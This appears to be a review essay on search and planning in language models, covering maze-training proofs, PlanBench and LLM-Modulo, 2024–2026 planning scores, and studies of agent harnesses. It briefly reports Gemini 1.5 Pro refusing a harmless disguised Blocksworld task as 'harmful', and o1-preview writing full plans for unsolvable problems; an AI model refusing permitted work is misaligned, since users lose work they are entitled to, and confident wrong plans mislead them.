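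The maze has a start, a fork and *W* branches. Each branch contains *K* "diamonds", pairs of nodes joined by *L* parallel links, and ends in a leaf. With three branches of three diamonds, it looks like this:

```
                ┌─ ◇ ─ ◇ ─ ◇ ─ leaf 1
start ── fork ──┼─ ◇ ─ ◇ ─ ◇ ─ leaf 2
                └─ ◇ ─ ◇ ─ ◇ ─ leaf 3
```

The model has to reach a target leaf. At first it can identify the links at each node but picks one at random, with equal probability for every link, including the one it has just used.

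Now suppose the model trains on the shortest paths from the start to each leaf. These paths only go forward, so it learns to keep going forward once it is facing that way. They contain no dead ends, so its behavior when facing backward stays random. If it enters a wrong branch, it runs straight to the leaf and then has to find its way out.

With five parallel links, getting back through one diamond requires two lucky choices. At the far side, the model has to take one of the five links across the diamond instead of turning around (probability 5/6). At the near side, it has to take the single link that leads further back instead of one of the five that lead forward again (probability 1/6). The chance of making both choices is 5/36, or about 14%. After a wrong choice, its training makes it go all the way to the leaf again, so to escape it has to get through every diamond in a row.

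Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on its own attempts, which include wrong branches. The reward is higher for reaching the target in fewer steps, so attempts that leave a wrong branch quickly score better. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to continue in its current direction, so it follows a branch to the end, returns to the fork and chooses again.

The reward-trained model needs on the order of WK steps to reach a target, while the imitating model needs on the order of W·Lᴷ. With W = K = 15 and L = 5, and ignoring constants, that is 225 steps against about 4.6 × 10¹¹. In a simulation of this case, the reward-trained model settled at 900 steps, or 4WK. The estimate for the imitating model is too low here, because a 5/36 chance per diamond means that each diamond multiplies the time by about 7.2, not 5.

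An outside program can make up for most of the missing skill by stopping the model from using the same link twice in the same direction. The imitating model then needs only on the order of WKL steps, or 1,125 in this example. The reward-trained model gains essentially nothing from this help. A base model can also learn to retreat efficiently by imitating the reward-trained model's full attempts, because these include dead ends. The proof therefore shows a weakness in imitating perfect solutions, not in training on search records such as those in Stream of Search.

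The setting is much simpler than language. The model is a table of probabilities that depends only on the last link it used, so it has no memory of which branches it has tried. Its choice at the fork stays random, and because the target does not affect its choices, it can learn to leave a wrong branch but not to avoid one. Each attempt continues until it reaches the target, so there are no problems on which every attempt fails. The model could also already retreat by chance before the rewards began. The proof shows how reward can turn an occasional action into a reliable procedure, which agrees with the Countdown results, but it does not show reward producing an action that the model never took before.

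### How well reasoning models search

R1 reasons longer on harder problems. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. But it reasons too long about some simple questions, and on hard ones it can get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning.

R1's search within a single output sometimes misses answers that it finds on other attempts. On AIME 2024, it solved 79.8% of problems in a single attempt. A vote over several attempts raised this to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90.0% of problems. If R1 searched thoroughly within one output, starting again would help less. An outer program that only runs the model several times and picks the most common answer can therefore still help a model that has learned to search.

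A game about combining elements to discover new ones tests exploration more directly. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that R1 came close to human performance and repeated known combinations less often than traditional language models. But it spent more of its attempts on new combinations that failed than people and o1 did, so it was worse at choosing what to try. R1 is an early reasoning model, and later ones may do better.

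One clear advantage of backtracking over parallel sampling is that later attempts can use what earlier ones found. *DeepSeek-R1* uses this to explain why voting helps ordinary models so little. Voting over 64 attempts per problem raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Comparing GPT-4o with R1 does not isolate the effect of backtracking, because the models also differ in their training and in how well they carry out each step.

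Qin and colleagues used small models to make a more controlled comparison of backtracking and parallel sampling. According to Wei and Kim's summary, reward training greatly improved the models that could backtrack. But it also improved the direct-solution model for Countdown, which wrote out no trial and error. So reward training can improve a model's search, or make search less necessary by improving its first guess.

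## Planning benchmarks, with and without an outside checker

Planning benchmarks grade the finished plan, so they can't show whether a model searched for it or guessed well. But they grade it very reliably, because researchers in automated planning have formal languages for describing problems, classical planners that solve them, and validators that test whether a plan works.

### How a program checks a plan

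In one Blocksworld problem from Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one, using a hand that holds one block at a time. GPT-4 produced this plan:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put down yellow.
3. Unstack red from blue.
4. Put down red.
5. Pick up orange.
6. Stack orange on red.

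Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which change the state. For example, putting down the yellow block requires the hand to be holding it, and leaves the block on the table and the hand empty. A validator goes through the plan in order, checking each action's preconditions and applying its effects, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. GPT-4's plan passes. Without step 2, the plan would fail at "unstack red", because the hand would still be holding the yellow block.

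The plan is longer than necessary, since orange could go on red without moving red first. The validator still accepts it because the task was to find any valid plan.

PlanBench has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and 285 Logistics problems about moving packages by truck and plane. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems. In a related test, it had to give the state that would result from a starting state and a sequence of legal actions. It was right only 31.8% of the time, so it often could not track the effects of a plan it was given.

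### The same problem under other names

PlanBench also contains disguised problems, in which misleading words or random strings replace the meaningful names. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) shows DeepSeek-R1's output on a disguised problem whose goal is that "object c craves object a". One candidate plan in the output is "feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a". In ordinary terms, this means unstacking d from c, putting d down, picking up c and stacking it on a.

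Mystery Blocksworld changes the names used in Blocksworld but keeps the rules, so the two versions are identical to a classical planner, which uses only the rules. Comparing a language model's scores on them tests whether it can plan from the rules in the prompt or depends on what it has learned about blocks from other text. GPT-4 scored 34.3% on the original and 4.3% on Mystery Blocksworld. When the prompt explained how to translate the names back, GPT-4 still scored only 10%.

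The drop shows that GPT-4 relied on the names. They may have helped it recall similar plans, or it may have used them as a heuristic for real planning. A person would probably also find the disguised version harder.

### The argument that models cannot plan alone

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose group created PlanBench, concluded that language models can't plan by themselves. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, make the case roughly as follows:

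1. A language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question is.
2. Principled reasoning takes longer on harder problems. For example, no procedure can decide within a fixed time whether any given theorem follows from any given set of logical statements. A model will still answer "yes" or "no" immediately.
3. The model can't be working out such answers, so it must be retrieving something similar from its training data. Its poor scores on disguised problems support this.
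4. A model that retrieves its answers can't reliably check them either. Checking is often easier than solving, but only for a system that actually calculates.
5. The model has still absorbed a great deal of knowledge, so it can propose useful candidate plans.
6. Sound external checkers, which never accept an invalid plan, must decide which candidates are correct.

The group's graph colouring experiments support the fourth step. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers, its score fell, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

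The first two steps are an informal version of the limit that a fixed number of layers places on a single pass. The third is stronger than they justify, because retrieval is not the only alternative to unlimited search. A single pass can search a small enough problem, as Saparov and colleagues' path-merging networks did.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

LLM-Modulo is the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues propose instead. It works as follows:

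1. The model proposes a complete plan.
2. A converter, often the model itself, translates the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. "Hard" critics, such as a validator, test whether the plan is correct. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models.
4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. The feedback can be a simple "no", one error or a full list of errors.
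5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the rounds run out.

When a validator critiqued GPT-4's plans for up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the Logistics problems. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems and 14% of Logistics problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, the loop solved only about 10%, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan for the validator to correct.

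Part of the improvement comes from having more attempts. If every attempt at every Blocksworld problem had an independent 34% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed on 99.8% of problems. The actual figure was 82%, which suggests the model kept failing on the same problems, even with feedback.

The loop guarantees that any plan it returns is correct according to the checkers. But it may return no plan, and a plan it returns can still be wrong if the checkers' rules are wrong or incomplete. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains with the same guarantee in four scheduling domains.

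Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a classical planner takes far less computation when it can solve the problem. They think the loop is more useful for problems that are hard to express in a planner's formal language, such as arranging a trip within a budget. On a travel-planning benchmark where the best prompting methods had solved 0.7% of problems with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the loop did about six times better. The model also helped list and program the checks.

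### More tokens, and what they mean

The obvious reply is that a model can write as many tokens as the problem needs, and the theorems about chain of thought show that this greatly extends what it can compute. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a 2024 footnote, where they say that prompting or training a model to work step by step changes the nature of the original prompt or training.

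In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) used a prompt that contains examples of searches with dead ends and has the model periodically restate the current state so that it doesn't lose track. With this prompt and no outside checker, models of the GPT-4 generation exceeded the human score of about 78% on Blocksworld. The models searched in their own text, following a pattern that people supplied.

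The examples did not have to show sensible searches. Sel and colleagues built some from random jumps between failed attempts, followed by the correct final steps. On the Game of 24, the model solved 70% of puzzles with these examples and 71% with examples based on human intuition.

Kambhampati argues that written tokens can help a model without being a record of its reasoning. The main evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on search records from A∗ to find paths through mazes, as Lehnert and colleagues had done. For one model, they paired each maze and its correct path with the search record from a different maze. A program then checked the paths and the records that the models wrote for new mazes.

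| What the model learned to write before the path | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | – |
| The A∗ record for the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| The A∗ record for a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The swapped records helped as much as the real ones, although they contained no information about the maze. Some of the benefit that Lehnert and colleagues found may therefore have come from writing extra tokens rather than from learning to search. In a model trained on another kind of maze, reward training raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that had a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

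A longer output also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is doing more work. On familiar mazes, the length of a model's record closely followed the length of A∗'s, but this relationship disappeared on an unfamiliar kind of maze. On grids with no walls, where A∗ needs very few steps, a model often wrote until it ran out of space.

These experiments show that search-like text doesn't prove a model is searching, but they leave open whether such text ever affects the model's answer. On familiar mazes, the model trained on real records nearly always wrote a valid record before a correct path, and it may have used that record to find the path. A more direct test would be to alter a record partway through and see whether the path changes.

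Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. They also describe training with verifiable rewards as moving the LLM-Modulo checker from inference into training. On this account, a reasoning model that plans without help still gets part of its ability from an outside checker, whose judgements shaped its weights.

### Unaided scores from 2024 to 2026

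OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, was a test of the claim that models can't plan alone. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran an early version, o1-preview, on PlanBench within a week of its release. The models in this comparison received no worked examples:

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
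| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

When random strings replaced the misleading words, o1-preview still solved 37.3%. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps. Out of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld problems, it identified only 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54. It took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem, while Fast Downward took a quarter of a second on a personal computer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) combines both approaches by putting o1 in a loop with a sound checker, to raise its scores and guarantee its answers.

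*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a much harder test, with 360 new tasks across eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The language models had no tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes per task. A later version of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model from Google.

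| System | Standard tasks solved, out of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models can't produce valid plans without an outside checker is out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more standard tasks than any of the classical planners, and it solved only 14 fewer when random strings replaced the meaningful names.

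Results varied widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks in Childsnack, which has repetitive action patterns, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. The classical planners used a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Classical planners are still clearly better when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

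Newer models still have trouble with less standard planning problems. *MindTopo* (September 2026) is a benchmark that tests reasoning and planning about topology, such as whether things are connected or enclosed. GPT-6 Astra had the best averages in the main results, scoring 49.8% on planning and 59.5% on reasoning. On the easy planning tasks it scored 81.9%, while people scored 99.9%. Every model did worse at planning than at reasoning.

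### Finding a plan and carrying it out

A model can fail because it doesn't find a plan or because it makes a mistake while writing one out. This distinction was central to a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder.

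On easy versions, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. On medium versions, reasoning models did better, even when both kinds could use the same number of tokens. On hard versions, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned problem-solving skills that generalise.

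The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes

2ᴺ − 1

moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for 15. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test had measured how much the models could write. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, but the limit was 64,000. Some models even stated that they were stopping to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small.

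Lawsen also noticed that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, yet the models were counted as failing them. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing versions with six or more pairs of people and the Hanoi versions with more than 12 disks.

They replied that the length limit can't explain most of the failures. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the failures start well before the limit and suggests that models cut their lists of moves short. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near its beginning.

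Even so, we can learn little about search from the Hanoi failures. A simple rule determines each move, so the player has no alternatives to compare. Small errors can also add up over 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, as we would expect if the models already knew the method but failed to carry it out.

River Crossing is better evidence that models fail to find a plan. Three actors and their three agents must cross in a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The solution takes only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule after about four. The same model was nearly perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so the models may have had few examples to learn from.

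Later models can carry out much longer plans. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for Miconic, a domain about operating lifts. The length of a plan is therefore no longer a general barrier, though this result doesn't show that GPT-5 would solve River Crossing.

With Lawsen's short program, the model only finds the method, and a computer carries it out. *GenePlan* (2026) applies the same division to planning benchmarks. A language model writes planning programs and improves them over repeated rounds. The programs scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means always matching the best known plan, and Fast Downward scored 0.93. Removing the meaningful names made the model much worse at writing working programs, so finding the method still depended partly on familiar language.

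### What a score cannot reveal

A model can produce a valid plan without search. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often solved Blocksworld problems by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works without backtracking or comparing alternatives. It still requires planning, because the goal determines the order of the final moves. GPT-4's six-step plan for the red and orange blocks fits the same pattern.

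Disguising the names does not fully rule out recall either. Gemini regularly recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone, so it could have used strategies from its training. But it never recognised the other four, and on those it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than on the standard versions, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

You also can't tell from a score where any search took place, because written search and external search could produce the same plan. OpenAI kept o1's design secret, so Valmeekam and colleagues could only guess whether it wrote a single chain of thought, which would be written search, or whether extra software explored several and selected one, which would be external search.

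Failures are just as hard to interpret. PlanBench counts an answer as wrong if its software can't extract a plan from the text. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt Mystery Blocksworld on the grounds that answering would be harmful. *The Illusion of Thinking* prompted models to solve Blocksworld in the fewest possible moves, which is much harder than finding any valid plan, although its checker also accepted longer valid plans.

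Length limits can matter even more. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reports tests that limited models to 2,048 tokens of output. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 of its reasoning tokens on a single task, so a model may score low under the smaller limit only because it ran out of tokens.

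## The same model in different agent software

The software around a model, called a harness, controls output limits and many other settings. It matters even more for agents, which work on a task over many turns by running commands, editing files or playing a game. Researchers have begun to run the same model in several harnesses on the same tasks. If the results differ, the harness matters, but the reason may be something other than a search procedure, such as a longer memory.

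### One turn of an agent's loop

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures. C selects what the model sees, U carries out the model's response and updates the state of the task, and T determines when to stop. As long as T(sₜ) = 0, the harness repeats

cₜ = C(sₜ)  
aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)  
sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the current state, cₜ is the text that the model receives, and aₜ is a response drawn from the model's probabilities π. For an agent that has to repair a faulty program, one turn might go like this:

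1. The harness puts together the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and as much of the history as fits.
2. The model responds with an action, such as a command to run a test.
3. The harness runs the command, shortens the output if it is too long, and adds it to the history.
4. The harness checks whether the model has declared the task finished or has reached a limit on turns or time. If not, the next turn begins.

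In this loop, the model usually chooses every action, including when to give up on one repair and try another. A Tree of Thoughts program, by contrast, stores the branches and selects which ones to continue.

### Procedure and access

Some harnesses impose part of a search procedure. They may require a plan before the first action, force a retry after each failure, or generate several solutions and pick one. Other components only give the model access to resources such as tools, a record of earlier turns, or test results. This access can greatly improve a search without determining which options the model tries.

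In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured several components separately by adding them one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line. They used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the model has to rebuild a program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. The components included subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle part of the task and have their own history.

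| Component added | What it mainly provides | Change for Qwen3.7-Max | Change for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | Access | +4.57 points | +3.54 points |
| A to-do list, with reminders to update it | Procedure | Small gain | Small gain |
| Compression of earlier turns | Less access, at lower cost | −4.86 points | −3.85 points |
| Subagents for general roles, such as design or testing | Procedure | Loss | Loss |
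| Subagents for studying the original program, comparing behavior and reviewing the result | Procedure | +5.91 points | +4.46 points |
| All components, including written guides | Both | +7.37 points | +6.21 points |

An imposed procedure helped most when people had designed it for this kind of task. Even then, the main agent kept control and called the subagents as needed.

The full harness also changed how the model explored. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, Qwen3.7-Max ran the original program 133 times in the minimal harness and passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. When rebuilding a calendar program, it ran the original only 3 times before it started writing in the minimal harness and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 45 runs and 75% in the full harness. Hu and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations,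 but the number of runs also became less extreme in the full harness across the whole test.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and harness and attributes much of the variation to how the harness reports failures to the model, resumes interrupted work, and determines that a task is finished. None of these specifies which option the model should try next. However, the analysis is based on few matched runs.

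### Small differences on average

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether a model works best in its own vendor's harness, as many developers assume. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's. Both also ran in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from different companies. The test used 80 private programming tasks, with two runs of each combination.

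| Model | Vendor's harness | Neutral harness | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

The intervals are wide enough that either harness could be several points better. The average for Opus also combines two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks that involved existing code, but 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems. A contrast this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose to split the tasks this way after seeing the results. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern and solved every contest problem in both harnesses. The 80 tasks were also not a random sample. The two vendors' systems had disagreed on 30% of them in an earlier round, compared with 9% of the full collection.

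The result for Opus depends heavily on how the study graded runs that hit the time limit. Opus hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs in the neutral harness, compared with one run in Anthropic's harness. The study graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 unfinished runs passed. If the study had counted unfinished runs as failures, the neutral harness would have scored about 43% instead of 50%, and Anthropic's would have looked clearly better.

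In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although both took a similar number of turns.

Vats and Golev mention that part of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Their figures for Qwen in Goose work out at about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for a harness that sends the model instructions and a growing history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a smaller difference on 642 tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in all three harnesses. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of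 the variation in whether attempts succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three strong models.

The harnesses in Vats and Golev's study also failed in different ways, in similar patterns for both models. Goose often stopped without a solution. OpenHands-SDK, which has built-in retries and verification steps, more often submitted wrong solutions or used up its turns. OpenCode more often ran out of time. A harness can therefore affect when a search ends even if it has little effect on how often the search succeeds.

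A model can have similar average scores in two harnesses while solving different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that Qwen succeeded in only one of two harnesses on 134 of 570 cases, 75 in one and 59 in the other. Some of these differences would appear even if the same harness were run twice. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organizing scattered information, rerunning the same system changed the score on an individual task by 5.9 points on average, while the average over all tasks changed by at most 0.4 points.

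A harness can make a much bigger difference to a weaker model. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), Naresh Jain had coding agents build the same web service ten times with a harness and ten times without. The harness supplied interface specifications, examples and test feedback during the work. A run succeeded only if the finished service passed all 178 tests in a separate set.

| Model | Successful runs without the harness | Successful runs with the harness | Cost per run without | Cost per run with |
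|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.41 | $2.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | – | $0.27 |

Luna's improvement is too large to plausibly be chance, even with only ten runs in each condition. The harness gave Luna information and a way to find its mistakes, but Luna still had to work out how to fix them. Sol already had a perfect score, so only a harder task could have shown an improvement.

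### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

Some studies have found much larger effects. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that a comparison by Starace on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, found differences of up to 28 points between harnesses running the same model. The most striking case is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses.

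| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two harnesses differ in how they handle memory. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only what it writes in visible notes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize mentions no rule in either harness for which moves to try or when to abandon an idea.

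The 36-point gap at maximum effort is therefore strong evidence that agents need a good record of their own work, but not that they need a search procedure from outside. A player who forgets having ruled out an explanation of a game will test it again. Consistent with this, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter in the games it solved in both harnesses.

The scores do not show which of the two features mattered more. The gap was even wider, at more than 61 points, with reasoning effort set to none. That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so keeping more of the conversation may account for much of the benefit.

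News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Changing the model within that harness therefore raised the score by 55 points, more than changing the harness did for Astra at maximum effort. Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a similar example from the benchmark's public games, where an agent harness called Prime scored 95.5% with Claude Opus 5 and 25.7% with a model called Terra.

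Imposing a procedure can also help on these games. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares a general agent running GPT-5.6 Sol with one whose developers had prescribed how to organize the work. The second agent did better, even though the general agent had the information and tools to develop the same procedures itself.

### Whether stronger models gain less

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* says that harnesses contain assumptions about what Claude cannot do on its own, and that developers should retest these assumptions as Claude improves. Anthropic seems to have followed this advice. According to timetobuildbob's *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, the company removed a fixed division of work into "sprints" from one of its harnesses because Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a long project coherent without them.

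Hu and colleagues looked for the same trend across model generations. They began with public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, and calculated how many more points other harnesses scored than mini-SWE-agent.

| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | +13.6 | +5.5 | – |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 | +4.1 | – |
| Tools | +10.4 | +7.5 | +5.6 |

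Part of this decline occurs because better models leave fewer failures to fix. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent failed on 47.2% of the tasks, and OpenHands reduced those failures by 29%. With Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenHands reduced failures by only 16%, so its contribution shrank even relative to the number of failures left to fix. The Tools harness reduced failures by about the same share with both models, 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

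Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a more elaborate harness, on 300 software faults. OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest little, the middle ones more, and the strongest by only 0.6 points.

On ProgramBench and another set of open-ended tasks, however, the pattern reversed. Only the stronger models used OpenCode well, while weaker ones gained little or nothing from it. On the full ProgramBench set, OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that fixing a reported fault follows a fairly standard routine, which newer models may have practiced in training. Rebuilding a whole program gives a capable model more opportunities to use the harness's features.

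A model may also be too weak to benefit from a better harness. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes repeated attempts to improve a harness for a planning benchmark without changing the models. Three small models whose first plans scored between 0.13 and 0.17 gained nothing. In five other cases, the first plans scored at least 0.27 and better harness code could still fix many of the failures. Scores rose by 0.063 to 0.136 in four of those five.

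Comparisons between models of the same period also disagree about whether the harness matters more for weaker or stronger models. In InfoOrgBench, the harness made the largest difference for two of the weaker models, while the difference for the other seven was at most 2.3 points. In *ShellBench* (2026), which ran eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks, the typical gap between a model's best and worst harness was 6.2 points across all the models and 9.9 points for the best five.

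Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among frontier models. ShellBench's results don't support this claim, at least for its tasks. Among its five best models, the choice of model explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, while the harness explained a smaller but still considerable 16.5%.

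The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) plotted how many points 13 models lost when moved from their vendor's harness to a generic one against their scores on a general intelligence index. Models with higher index scores tended to lose less. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points and GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8. But the index explained only about 30% of the variation, and the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had almost the same index score but lost 9.8 and 0.8 points. Each loss also depends on how good the vendor's harness is, not only on the model.

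The evidence supports the claim better for procedure than for access. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) varied planning, tools and memory separately across four models. A planning component made weaker models more accurate but mainly saved money for stronger ones. Memory made a large difference to Astra, one of the strongest models of its time. The experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol show that procedure can still help a strong model in an unfamiliar environment.

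### Other causes of a difference

A harness may affect results for reasons unrelated to search. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 software faults, with the model limited to 20,480 tokens of context. One configuration solved 43 and the other 72. Their results on the same benchmark were close when the limit was much larger, so most of the advantage came from coping with limited context. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, two harnesses lost 13 attempts because they used a different copy of the program Node from the one used for grading.

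Small samples can make a harness seem more important than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on a customer-service test fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when only the harness's strategy setting changed. The difference was four tasks out of 15, which was not statistically significant. All three models in the test scored lowest with ReAct, a format in which the model writes a thought before each action.

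A related problem arises when software repeatedly rewrites a harness to raise its score on a set of tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examines 21 cases in which this produced a significant gain. On average, 54% of the gain came from fitting the harness to those particular tasks and 14% from using more computation.

Vendors may also tune a harness and a model to each other, though this doesn't always help. *From Evidence to Action* reports that DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in the company's own harness than in a neutral one, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its associated harness. Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference.

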